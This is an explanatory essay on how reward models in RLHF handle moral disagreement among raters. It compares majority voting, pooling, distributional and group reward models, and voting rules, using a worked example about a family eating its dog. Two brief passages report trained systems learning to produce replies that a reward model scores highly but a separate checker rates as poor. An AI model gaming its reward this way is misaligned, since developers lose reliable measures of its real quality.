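The table shows how to interpret the answers of two raters, one of whom prefers C and the other P.

| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
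|---|---|---|
| At least one switches when asked again and gives no new reason | Noise, or an opinion made up on the spot | Reflection can change minds, and guessers sometimes repeat an answer |
| They agree about the act, and both repeat their choice of reply | Different standards for replies, or a misread task | They may differ over tone, safety or what "better" means |
| One expects harm and the other does not, and an assurance that the first rater believes ends the condemnation | Factual dispute | If the rater doubts the assurance, the test is inconclusive |
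| Neither expects harm, and one calls the act wrong at home but fine where it is customary | Social convention | The rater may just be reluctant to criticize foreigners |
| Neither expects harm, both repeat their answers, and one calls the act wrong everywhere | Moral difference | The rater may have in mind a harm that the questions missed, or condemn any broken rule |

Many pairs will fit more than one row, since one person can object on several grounds. Answers to the questions about offense and interference do not determine which row a pair fits, but they can help explain why a rater chose a reply. A rater might consider the meal wrong everywhere and still prefer P because it says the dinner was the family's own business.

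The procedure is more reliable for groups than for individuals. Suppose that 60 percent of raters choose C over P, 40 percent choose P, and 10 percent of all raters switch in the second session. If only guessers switch, and they choose each reply equally often, half of them would repeat their answer by chance, so about 20 percent of the raters were guessing. That leaves about 50 percent who steadily prefer C and 30 percent who steadily prefer P. The developer could conclude, without deciding which individuals to remove, that guessing does not explain the split.

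## What does a standard reward model learn from a divided vote?

A reward model has to learn from the labels a developer keeps, even where they conflict. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies about the family that ate its dog. Reply C condemns the family, reply P says the family did nothing wrong, and 60 raters prefer C. The developer can take a majority vote and train on the single label "C over P". Or the developer can pool the labels, by training either on all 100 or on one label with the value 0.6.

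A majority vote removes the 40 dissenters before training starts, so the data is the same as if everyone had chosen C. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines labels for hateful and offensive posts, suggests that majority voting makes models overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. Its extension of this argument to reward models is only a hypothesis. The dataset also had only three raters per post, so a two-to-one split could mean that one of them misread the post.

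According to *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), developers conventionally ask one rater to judge each pair, so many preference datasets contain no votes. The reward model can then learn about a division of opinion only from many similar prompts that different people have labeled differently.

### From a vote share to a score gap

Pooling keeps the vote share, at least when there are only two replies. Let p be the share of raters who prefer C, and let d be the score gap r(C) − r(P). The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a rater will choose C with probability s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Each label for C adds −log s(d) to the loss and each label for P adds −log(1 − s(d)), so the average loss is:

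L(d) = −p log s(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − s(d))

The slope of this curve works out to s(d) − p. The loss therefore falls as long as the predicted chance is below the real share, and rises once the prediction is too high. It is lowest where s(d) = p, and solving that for d gives:

d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even vote between two responses produces a gap of 0 between their scores, a 60 percent vote a gap of about 0.41, and a 90 percent vote a gap of about 2.2. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove more generally that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data is unlimited, the reward model with the lowest loss has the true scores.

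With a majority label, p is 1 and the formula gives no finite gap. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap stops growing only when training ends or other pairs limit the scores. Majority voting also exaggerates the majority's share across many similar prompts. Suppose a third of all raters prefer condemning replies and five people judge each pair. The majority will condemn on only about a fifth of the pairs, so the reward model will train on a split of roughly 80 to 20 when the raters' actual split is 67 to 33.

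Even with pooling, a small gap is ambiguous. It could mean that everyone finds C and P about equally good, or that half the raters are sure the family did wrong and the other half are sure it did not. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a formula that separates these cases if some raters answer the same question twice:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (chance that two raters differ − chance that one rater's two answers differ)

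When a vote splits evenly, two raters picked at random disagree about half the time. If everyone is guessing, one rater asked the same question twice also gives different answers half the time, so persistent disagreement is 0. If everyone has a firm view, nobody's answer changes, so persistent disagreement is 1. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use the raters' identities, so in both cases the reward model learns a gap of 0 between the two responses' rewards.

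### Mixing raters from Recife and Philadelphia

The vote share depends on whom the developer hires. In the 1993 interviews, 60 percent of lower-class adults in Recife and 7 percent of students in Philadelphia judged the dog meal wrong everywhere. Nobody asked them to compare chatbot replies, so assume that everyone who judged the meal wrong everywhere prefers C to P and that everyone else prefers P. If a share q of the raters resembles the Recife group and the rest resemble the Philadelphia group, then:

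p = 0.60q + 0.07(1 − q) = 0.07 + 0.53q

With equal numbers from each group, 33.5 percent of raters prefer C. That share rises to 49.4 percent if 80 percent of the raters come from Recife, and to 54.7 percent if 90 percent do. The majority switches from P to C when Recife supplies about 81 percent of the raters, even though opinions about the dog stay the same in both cities.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for a similar effect in MultiPref, where two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of replies. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent of those pairs.

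The 9.2 percent shows how often a label depends on which few people happened to judge the pair. It doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes, because a panel of two people is so small. If 80 percent of each group preferred the same reply and nobody called a tie, the two panels would still, by chance, pick opposite replies in about 11 percent of the cases where both were unanimous.

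These reversals mostly cancel out in averages. When Jha ranked the six AI systems in MultiPref, the ranking was the same whichever group's labels he used. But a reward model trains on individual labels, so he expects the reversals to affect it more, though he has not tested this.

### What optimization does to a small gap

A 54.7 percent vote for C produces a score gap of 0.19 in its favor. Training the AI system on these scores can make it give one reply much more often than another, even when the gap between their scores is small.

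A system trained only to maximize its score does best by giving the top-scoring reply every time. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a 51 percent majority prefers one reply, and the system would give that reply 100 percent of the time. They call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse." *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, repeats the result.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is a strength, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its old one. Moving a little probability from P to C then gains d in score but costs β times the amount by which the log odds of C against P have already changed. The gain and the cost balance when the log odds have changed by d/β, so the best system satisfies:

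odds of C against P = starting odds × exp(d/β) = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives C and P equally often. If β is 1, the trained system gives C exactly as often as raters prefer it. If β is 0.1, the trained system's odds of giving C equal the odds in the vote raised to the tenth power. When 54.7 percent of the vote favors C, the odds rise from about 1.21 to 1 in the vote to more than 6 to 1 in the trained system, which gives C about 87 percent of the time.

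| Raters from Recife | Raters who prefer C | Score gap, C minus P | C given if β = 1 | C given if β = 0.1 | C given with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.5% | −0.69 | 33.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 49.4% | −0.02 | 49.4% | 44% | 0% |
| 90% | 54.7% | 0.19 | 54.7% | 87% | 100% |

A third of the raters in the first row think the family did wrong, but a user would almost never get that answer. Raising the Recife share from 80 to 90 percent shifts the vote by only about 5 points but nearly doubles how often the system's answer is that the family did wrong. Xiao and colleagues report that at a β of 0.1, any reply with more than 70 percent support gets over 99 percent of the output. By the formula above, 62 percent support is enough to reach that share.

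Near an even vote, small errors in measuring opinion can change the output a great deal. The confidence interval for the Recife figure runs from about 42 to 75 percent. If 80 percent of the raters came from Recife, the system would condemn the family either 0.2 percent or 99 percent of the time, depending on which end of that interval was correct.

The calculation makes several assumptions that fail in practice, including that the starting model is neutral. Suppose that before training the system gave P nine times as often as C. Even with 90 percent of the raters from Recife, the trained system would give C only about 42 percent of the time, although most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues found that real starting models are often far from neutral. When two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, wrote pairs of replies, one reply was frequently far more probable than the other.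 They suspect that length is the cause, since a long text is a less probable sequence of words than a short one. The penalty that protects a minority reply can therefore also preserve an imbalance that did not come from the raters.

The formula also describes the result of perfect training. Developers often stop training early, which leaves the system closer to where it began. Xiao and colleagues point out that this reduces the distortion without removing it, because the training target is still distorted. They also concede that real reward models tend to overfit their data, which makes the scale of the scores wrong. In that case, β may partly correct the error, and the amplification could be smaller than the table suggests.

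In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a toy system with eight prompts and eight possible replies, in which each prompt had one correct reply. A rater who never made a mistake supplied two labels per prompt, yet both the reward model and the system trained on it missed the best answers by a wide margin. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the data and disturbances during training. The percentages in the table are therefore better evidence of which way optimization pushes a divided vote than of what any particular system would do.

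Finally, the system could give replies other than C and P. If reply D, which describes the disagreement, scored well above both, the system would mostly give D.

### Do reward models recognize a contested question?

In principle, a developer who pools labels could find contested questions by looking for small score gaps. In their study of divided votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works.

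The ten causes of division they identified fall into four classes: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. Style covers length, format, technical complexity and taste in creative writing. Refusals cover disputes about safety, what the system can do, whether to comply at all, and which of two refusals is better. Errors, such as invented facts, were a factor in 14 percent of the MultiPref cases and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, so overlooked mistakes do not explain most of the disagreement.

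None of the ten causes is a moral disagreement about an act. The one closest to a choice between two moral tones is a choice between two refusals, which was a factor in 20 percent of the MultiPref cases. In one such case, the user asked a loaded question about why Latinos are privileged. One reply discussed privilege and oppression in general, and the other corrected the user.

The team then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and others on every rater's label, and tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the reward models' average predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring reply.

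| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters were divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Pooling made the reward models less confident overall, but the drop was not much larger for divided pairs. In MultiPref, the predictions for divided and undivided pairs were almost identical with either kind of label. The models did distinguish ties, so they had learned something about when two replies are equally good.

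Zhang and colleagues also ranked the test pairs by score gap and measured how well small gaps identified the contested ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Reward models built to predict a spread of scores did better.

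This need not contradict the derivation, in which pooling recovers the vote share exactly, because the derivation concerns one pair with plenty of labels and the reward models had never seen these pairs. To predict a divided vote, a model would have to infer from the text alone that people would disagree, after training on only a few labels per pair. The definition of a divided pair may also have contributed. It left out pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, so the replies in divided pairs may have differed more visibly than those in some agreed pairs.

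Replacing the reward model with an AI judge does not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to pick the better reply or declare a tie, it picked a winner for 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73 percent of those on which they agreed. When one reply complied with a request and the other refused, it usually favored the one that complied.

Padmakumar and colleagues found a related weakness when they compared a widely used reward model with human estimates of how ten people would vote. The correlation was 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable answers. The dog question would belong to the second group. The test set had only 150 pairs, and the vote shares came from three people guessing how others would vote, so 0.57 is a rough estimate. The difference between the two kinds of prompt is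 still larger than one would expect from chance.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of majority and pooled labels on four datasets. Pooled labels again produced smaller score gaps, and majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate. One of their measures of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On the PPE-P benchmark, the reward model trained on pooled MultiPref labels scored 0.236. The one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always predicting 50 percent.

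On another benchmark, however, RewardBench, the majority-trained version of the same model did better, with 76 percent accuracy against 72. But when Fang and colleagues used their reward models to train an AI system, the system soon learned to produce replies that the majority-trained model scored highly but that a separate reward model, used to check them, rated as poor. The reward model trained on pooled labels did better in this test.

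### What pooling does with more than two replies

A single score per reply can reproduce any vote between C and P, but not every set of votes among C, P and D. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which reply gets the highest score when the votes can't be reproduced. The result covers the general case of hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's moral views or the instructions the rater received.

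Training a reward model on all raters' pooled votes provably ranks replies by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of replies equally often, that the data is unlimited, and that the reward model can assign any scores.

An invented vote on the dog question shows how this differs from majority rule. Suppose 55 percent of raters think the family did wrong and rank the replies C, D, P. The other 45 percent rank them D, P, C. C wins a majority against each of the other replies, but D has the highest Borda score, 72.5 percent, because it beats P unanimously and loses to C by only 45 to 55. C scores 55 percent and P scores 22.5 percent.

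The reward model therefore gives D the highest score, and the Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that 63 percent of raters prefer D to C, when only 45 percent do. So pooling can misstate a vote share even with unlimited data, because no set of three scores fits all three votes. Many people might welcome this outcome, since D is nobody's last choice, but it depends on which replies the developer showed to raters, and without D the same raters would make C the winner.

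Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 55 percent who favor C pretend to prefer P to D, D's score falls to 45 percent and P's rises to 50, so C wins with 55. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a well-known property of the Borda count.

The researchers also found an effect of hidden context in a real dataset. Half of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data record which reply was more helpful, and the other half record which was more harmless. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then compared their scores for safe and harmful replies to prompts designed to trick an AI system. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness labels. The model trained on both, without information about which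 instruction each rater had followed, preferred the harmful reply 25 percent of the time.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its mostly wealthy users. The wealthy users slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, while the poorer users badly need the information. Telling everyone about the grants would do more good on average, but the reward model learns to favor answers that leave them out because most users prefer those answers.

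The ranking does match the average benefit when differences between raters affect every reply in the same random way, as careless scoring might. Moral views are unlikely to have this effect, since they should change a rater's opinion of C and P much more than their opinion of a bland reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many labels it has. A rater who finds P deeply offensive gives the same label as one who finds it slightly worse than C, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to ask how much they mind.

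## Which methods keep the disagreement, and what does each cost?

To learn how much raters mind a reply, a developer can ask them to score it from 0 to 1. Suppose group A thinks the family did wrong to eat its dog. It gives 1 to reply C, which condemns the family, 0.7 to reply D, which describes the disagreement, and 0 to reply P, which permits the meal. Group B, which makes up 80 percent of the raters, gives C 0, D 0.7 and P 1. Even though everyone's opinion is known in this invented example, the best reply depends on the rule for combining the scores.

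| Rule | C | D | P | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value across raters | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | P |
| Borda count | 20% | 50% | 80% | P |
| Value to the worst-off group | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | D |

P has the highest average value, 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The Borda count, which a reward model trained on pooled labels resembles, also ranks P first, using only the rankings. Under the worst-off rule, a reply's score is its value to the group that likes it least, so D wins because it is the only reply that neither group values at 0. Choosing D over P lowers the value for each member of group B by 0.3 and raises it for each member of group A by 0.7.

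The first two rules can also produce different winners. If B's share fell to 65 percent, D would have the higher average, at 0.7 against 0.65 for P. P would still win the Borda count, because that method doesn't measure how much both groups like D.

To keep the disagreement, a developer needs both a model that represents what different raters value and a rule for turning those values into a reply. Some methods provide only one.

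### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each reply instead of one number. Some versions output a mean and a standard deviation, and others output a probability for each of several score levels. In the example, the raters' values for P have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while D has a mean of 0.7 and no spread. A model that learned these numbers would predict a higher average score for P, but also more disagreement about it.

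The main attraction is that this needs no new kind of data. The version with a mean and a standard deviation treats a rater's score for each reply as a random draw from a bell curve, and fits the curves to ordinary preference labels:

chance that a rater prefers C to P = Φ( (r(C) − r(P)) / √(s(C)² + s(P)²) )

Here r is the mean of a reply's score, s is the score's standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The choice is more predictable when the means are further apart and the scores are less spread out.

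When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models of this type on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the models predicted a wide spread of scores for replies on which the two instructions conflicted. Scoring replies by the low end of that spread instead of the mean made the reward model much less likely to rank a harmful reply higher when a prompt was designed to trick the system.

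The same caution would change the answer to the dog question. If the developer subtracts half a standard deviation from each mean, P scores 0.6 and D still scores 0.7. Any penalty above a quarter of a standard deviation makes D the best reply.

A bell curve fits a moral split badly, though, because it has one peak, while the values for P cluster at 0 and 1. Putting the true means and standard deviations into the formula gives a 60 percent chance that a rater prefers P to D, when 80 percent of raters do. A model with several score levels can have two peaks, but it still describes each reply separately, so it cannot represent that the raters who dislike P are the ones who like C.

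### Why comparisons may not determine the spread

Preference labels also do not determine the size of the spread, as Fang and colleagues prove for the bell-curve model. If C has a mean of 1, P has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts that 76 percent of raters prefer C. Doubling all the means and standard deviations also gives 76 percent, so the same labels fit mild and wide disagreement equally well.

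Their remedy is to collect two extra labels for a reply, which they call anchors. One records whether the reply is above a low threshold of quality, and the other whether it is above a high one. With real raters, the questions might be "Is this reply acceptable?" and "Is it good?" The shares of raters who say yes determine the mean and the spread:

s = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z_low − z_high)

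r = low threshold + s × z_low

z_low is the number for which Φ(z_low) equals the share above the low threshold, and z_high is the same for the high threshold. Put the thresholds at 0 and 1. If 84 percent of raters call C acceptable and 50 percent call it good, C has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If 98 percent call D acceptable and 50 percent call it good, D has the same mean but only half the spread. A direct vote between the two would be even and would not reveal this difference.

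Fang and colleagues trained a model on pooled MultiPref labels, and it was right about 72 percent of the time on RewardBench. Predicting a spread without anchors gave 73.2 percent. Adding anchors raised accuracy to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent, depending on the source of the anchor labels. On PPE-P, however, one version with anchors scored 58.2 percent, slightly below the 59.3 percent for pooled labels.

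The anchors also kept training stable when the researchers used the reward models to train an AI system, at least as scored by a separate reward model. Without the anchors, the system soon learned to exploit the reward model that predicted a spread.

It is less clear that the anchored models learned how much people disagree. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, not from people rating whether replies were acceptable. The theory assumes that anchors and preference labels reflect the same spread of opinion, but one judge's scores may not reflect human opinion at all. The extra labels may also have helped simply by adding information about quality from a stronger model, since the competing reward models in the main comparison did not receive them.

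The proof also doesn't show that a developer needs anchors just to find the most divisive replies, because doubling every mean and spread leaves the order of the spreads unchanged. But the model without anchors predicted spreads that closely tracked its means, which suggests that it had learned little about disagreement separately from the means.

### A reward model for each group

Another approach is to train several reward models, each on the labels of people who judge alike. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, combined this with the worst-off rule. Their method first sorts the raters:

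1. Start with a chosen number of reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's labels.
3. Retrain each model on the labels of its assigned raters.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

This requires an identifier for each rater and enough labels per person to recognize a pattern, but no information about nationality or religion. The AI system then trains in rounds. In each round, the developer calculates the average reward that every group gets from the system's current replies, finds the group with the lowest, and adjusts the system to raise that group's reward. The objective is:

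maximize over systems: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × (drift from the starting model)

β sets the strength of the usual penalty for drifting. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a system trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what a group could have had. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80 percent of the simulated raters wanted cheerful movie reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Standard training produced cheerful, long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced cheerful, short ones. One review can satisfy both groups, unlike a single verdict on the family's meal, which can't both condemn and permit it.

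In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated raters with contrasting preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained systems and had GPT-4 compare their replies with the starting model's. For one pair of groups, the system trained on the ten-to-one mixture won 55 percent of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45 percent by the minority's. The system trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5 percent and 60 percent, respectively.

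But the group reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so standard training on an even mixture is a fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the gain for the second group was 8 points in this pair and only 2 to 3 points in the other two. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The method also takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less, attributes this to training several reward models and then using reinforcement learning. It adds that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

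### How a tiny group can get a veto

The worst-off rule ignores group size. If group A shrank from 20 percent of raters to 0.1 percent, the average value of P would rise to 0.999, but the rule would still choose D. In a pool of 1,000 raters, 999 would each lose 0.3 so that one could gain 0.7.

Under the worst-off rule, a small group can block a reply that nearly everyone likes. Suppose one rater in ten thousand belongs to a third group that cannot bear any discussion of eating dogs. This group values a refusal to answer at 1 and every other reply at 0, while groups A and B value a refusal at 0.1. If the system must always give the same reply, it refuses, because refusal is the only option that no group values at 0. If the system may vary its replies, it refuses about 44 percent of the time and gives D otherwise.

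Such a group may not hold a real moral view, because the sorting step could put careless raters, or people who misread the scale, into their own cluster. Training would then optimize for that cluster's preferences whenever its reward was the lowest.

The rule also assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same for every group, and preference labels cannot establish this. Adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley-Terry scores changes no prediction, but it can change who counts as worst off:

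| Group A's scores for C, D, P | Group B's scores for C, D, P | Worst-off rule chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.7, 1 | D |
| 2, 1.7, 1 | 0, 0.7, 1 | P |
| 0, −0.3, −1 | 0, 0.7, 1 | C |

The raters' labels would be the same in all three rows, so a developer has to choose a common starting point, for example by measuring how much each group gains over the untrained system's replies. That is a decision about fairness, and the developer would still have to make it even with more labels of the same kind.

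### Changing the raters, the scale and the aggregation

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each judge five AI replies to prompts about gender. The raters scored each reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies.

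The researchers used the ratings to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether each reply showed emotional awareness.

To study the mix of raters, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White raters' ratings than with Black raters'.

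These differences do not show that one group's feedback is better. Conservative and Black raters tended to see more emotional awareness in the original replies, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect the other groups' standards. Two experts agreed with those scores about 85 percent of the time on 50 replies, but their judgments also depend on their own views of what counts as emotionally aware.

The other experiments changed the scale and the treatment of disagreement. The table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

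| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22 percent more than the two-point scale. The researchers converted the original answers to the shorter scales instead of collecting new ratings. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so some of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

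Using every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than using only the most common rating for each reply, which Ali and colleagues interpret as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But the full set was also about three times as large, with 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 replies, and the researchers describe no step to equalize the sizes. Raters disagreed in about 85 percent of cases, so the unanimous set would contain only around 260 replies.

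Averaging the ratings achieved nearly the same reduction as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves one label per reply and does not preserve disagreement. Ratings of 1 and 5, for example, have the same average as two neutral ratings. Using the most common rating did little better than picking one rater, probably because three or so raters choosing among five answers often tie, and the researchers broke ties at random. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority votes on small panels, but weak evidence that a model needs to represent the disagreement.

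It also had a clear measure of success, which was less toxicity. The dog question has no such measure, because some raters would consider a system that condemned the family less often an improvement and others would consider it a failure.

Raters within the same demographic group often disagreed about toxicity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Training a separate reward model for each group would therefore still average over much of the disagreement.

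### Individual rewards and chosen panels

A developer can go further and fit a reward to each person. Typically, one part of the model learns from all raters which features of a reply matter, and a short list of numbers for each rater records how much that rater cares about each feature. Training uses the ordinary reward-model loss but compares each label with the scores predicted for the rater who gave it. For a new user, the system estimates these numbers from a few of that user's choices.

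The method needs many labels from each person, including some on cases that separate people who give the same label for different reasons. Five ratings each, as Ali and colleagues collected, would reveal little. Marta, who expected harm, and Jonas, who cares about purity, gave identical labels on the dog story. A model could tell them apart only if they had also judged acts that clearly could not cause harm.

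If the system correctly classifies users by group, it can give C to members of group A and P to members of group B, and each user gets a reply they value at 1. A misclassified user gets a reply worth 0. The expected value to a member of either group therefore equals the system's accuracy for that group, which must exceed 70 percent to beat giving everyone D. Overall accuracy can be high even when every member of one group is misclassified, since a system that put everyone in B would be right 80 percent of the time but always wrong about A.

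Even perfect predictions would not settle what a model should say to the public. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates personalization from pluralism because predicting what one user wants does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population.

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer decides who sits on a panel and in what proportions, and the system combines the members' predicted judgments into a verdict. Ali and colleagues cite this work as evidence that modeling individual raters helps recover minority views that a majority vote loses.

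The panel's preference depends heavily on how the developer assigns seats. If the developer draws 12 panelists at random from the example's raters, group B has a majority about 98 percent of the time, so the panel nearly always prefers P. Giving each group six seats produces a tie, and giving group A seven produces a vote for C. Anyone can inspect the panel's composition and argue about it, which is an advantage over a hidden majority vote.

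The predictions may also be poor for the people a developer most wants to include. Saakyan and colleagues found that none of their four models reliably predicted judgments from two of the four quarters of the cultural map. Poor predictions for a group are harder to notice than its absence from the panel, because they make the group appear to be represented.

### Voting rules and their axioms

A developer who has real or predicted rankings from each rater can combine them with an explicit voting rule. Social choice theorists compare such rules by axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should satisfy.

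- Unanimity: if every rater prefers D to P, the rule ranks D above P.
- Independence: the order of C and D depends only on how raters order those two replies.
- Non-dictatorship: no single rater decides every outcome regardless of the others.

The Borda count fails independence. In the earlier vote, it ranked D above C, although 55 percent of raters preferred C to D. If P had not been an option, C would have won without any rater changing their mind about C or D.

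Comparing replies two at a time by majority vote satisfies independence but may give no winner. Suppose a third of raters rank the replies C, D, P, another third rank them D, P, C, and the rest, who want a verdict and dislike evasion, rank them P, C, D. Then two thirds prefer C to D, two thirds prefer D to P, and two thirds prefer P to C.

Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule based on rankings can satisfy all three axioms and always produce a consistent order. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that if a rule picks one winner from rankings and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

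A developer can avoid Arrow's result by using scores, as the average and the worst-off rule do. But scores are useful only if they are comparable between people. The worst-off rule needs a common zero, and the average needs a common unit. For example, if group A's values were all doubled, D would average 0.84 and beat P at 0.80. Bradley-Terry scores do not provide a common unit because they are larger for groups that choose more consistently, whether or not those groups care more.

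Approval voting requires less from raters. They mark every reply they find acceptable, as the Malaysian participants did for Chua and colleagues, and the reply with the most approvals wins. The outcome could depend on how "acceptable" is worded. If raters accept anything they value at 0.5 or more, D wins with 100 percent approval, while P gets 80 and C gets 20. If they accept only replies they value at 0.8 or more, D gets none and P wins.

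### From a known disagreement to a reply

Even if the developer has represented the disagreement perfectly, a user who asks about the dog still expects a reply. Wu and Bodhwani, building on earlier work, distinguish three things a system might do. It can cover the range of views people hold, answer from a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as it occurs in a population.

Reply D takes the first approach. It works well in the example because both groups value it at 0.7. If both valued it at only 0.3, the worst-off rule would favor choosing randomly between C and P, which gives each group an expected value of 0.5. Two users with the same question could then get opposite verdicts. D can also be inaccurate if it leaves out a view that many people hold or includes one that nobody holds.

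In the second approach, a user might ask how someone who cares about purity would see the meal. The system does not have to guess the user's own values, but it must describe the requested perspective faithfully, and its answer could change with the perspective and still be a stereotype. Most users will not specify a perspective, so the developer also needs a default.

Matching the population means giving P 80 percent of the time and C 20 percent, whoever is asking. This preserves the shares exactly, but its value is only 0.2 for group A and 0.8 for group B. The average value, 0.68, is lower than that of P or D. Matching shares makes more sense when a researcher wants to simulate a survey than when one person wants an answer.

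A model can also match the overall shares while making serious errors about individual groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group choose the same answer. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts the correct total of 50 percent. A developer who claims to represent each group therefore has to check the predictions for each one.

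Sometimes the system has to give a single verdict, for example when a company uses it to decide whether a post about the meal breaks its rules. Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. The system could report that the post is allowed and record what share of raters objected and why. The decision would still go against Group A, but a later reviewer could see its objection.

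## How do AI developers and their models handle such questions today?

Whether an AI system condemns the family that ate its dog depends only partly on how raters voted. Developers first train the system on large amounts of text, much of it about pets, meat and disgust. They also write rules for its behavior, tell raters what to reward, and often have another AI model compare replies. Any of these can outweigh a moral opinion that most raters share. Suppose all 100 raters think the family did wrong, but the company has told them to prefer replies that take no side on moral questions. If they follow the instruction, they choose reply D, which describes the disagreement. The reward model then gets no information about the raters' own opinion of what the family did.

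### Instructions to raters and feedback from AI

In their 2022 pipelines, OpenAI asked its raters specific questions about each reply, while Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In 2024, OpenAI published the *Large Language Model Spec*, the first draft of its rules for model behavior, which it intended as guidelines for the researchers and raters who create RLHF data. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, though it had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation. The defaults listed in *Introducing the Model Spec* included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A rater who followed them would have had a reason to choose D regardless of their own view on eating dogs.

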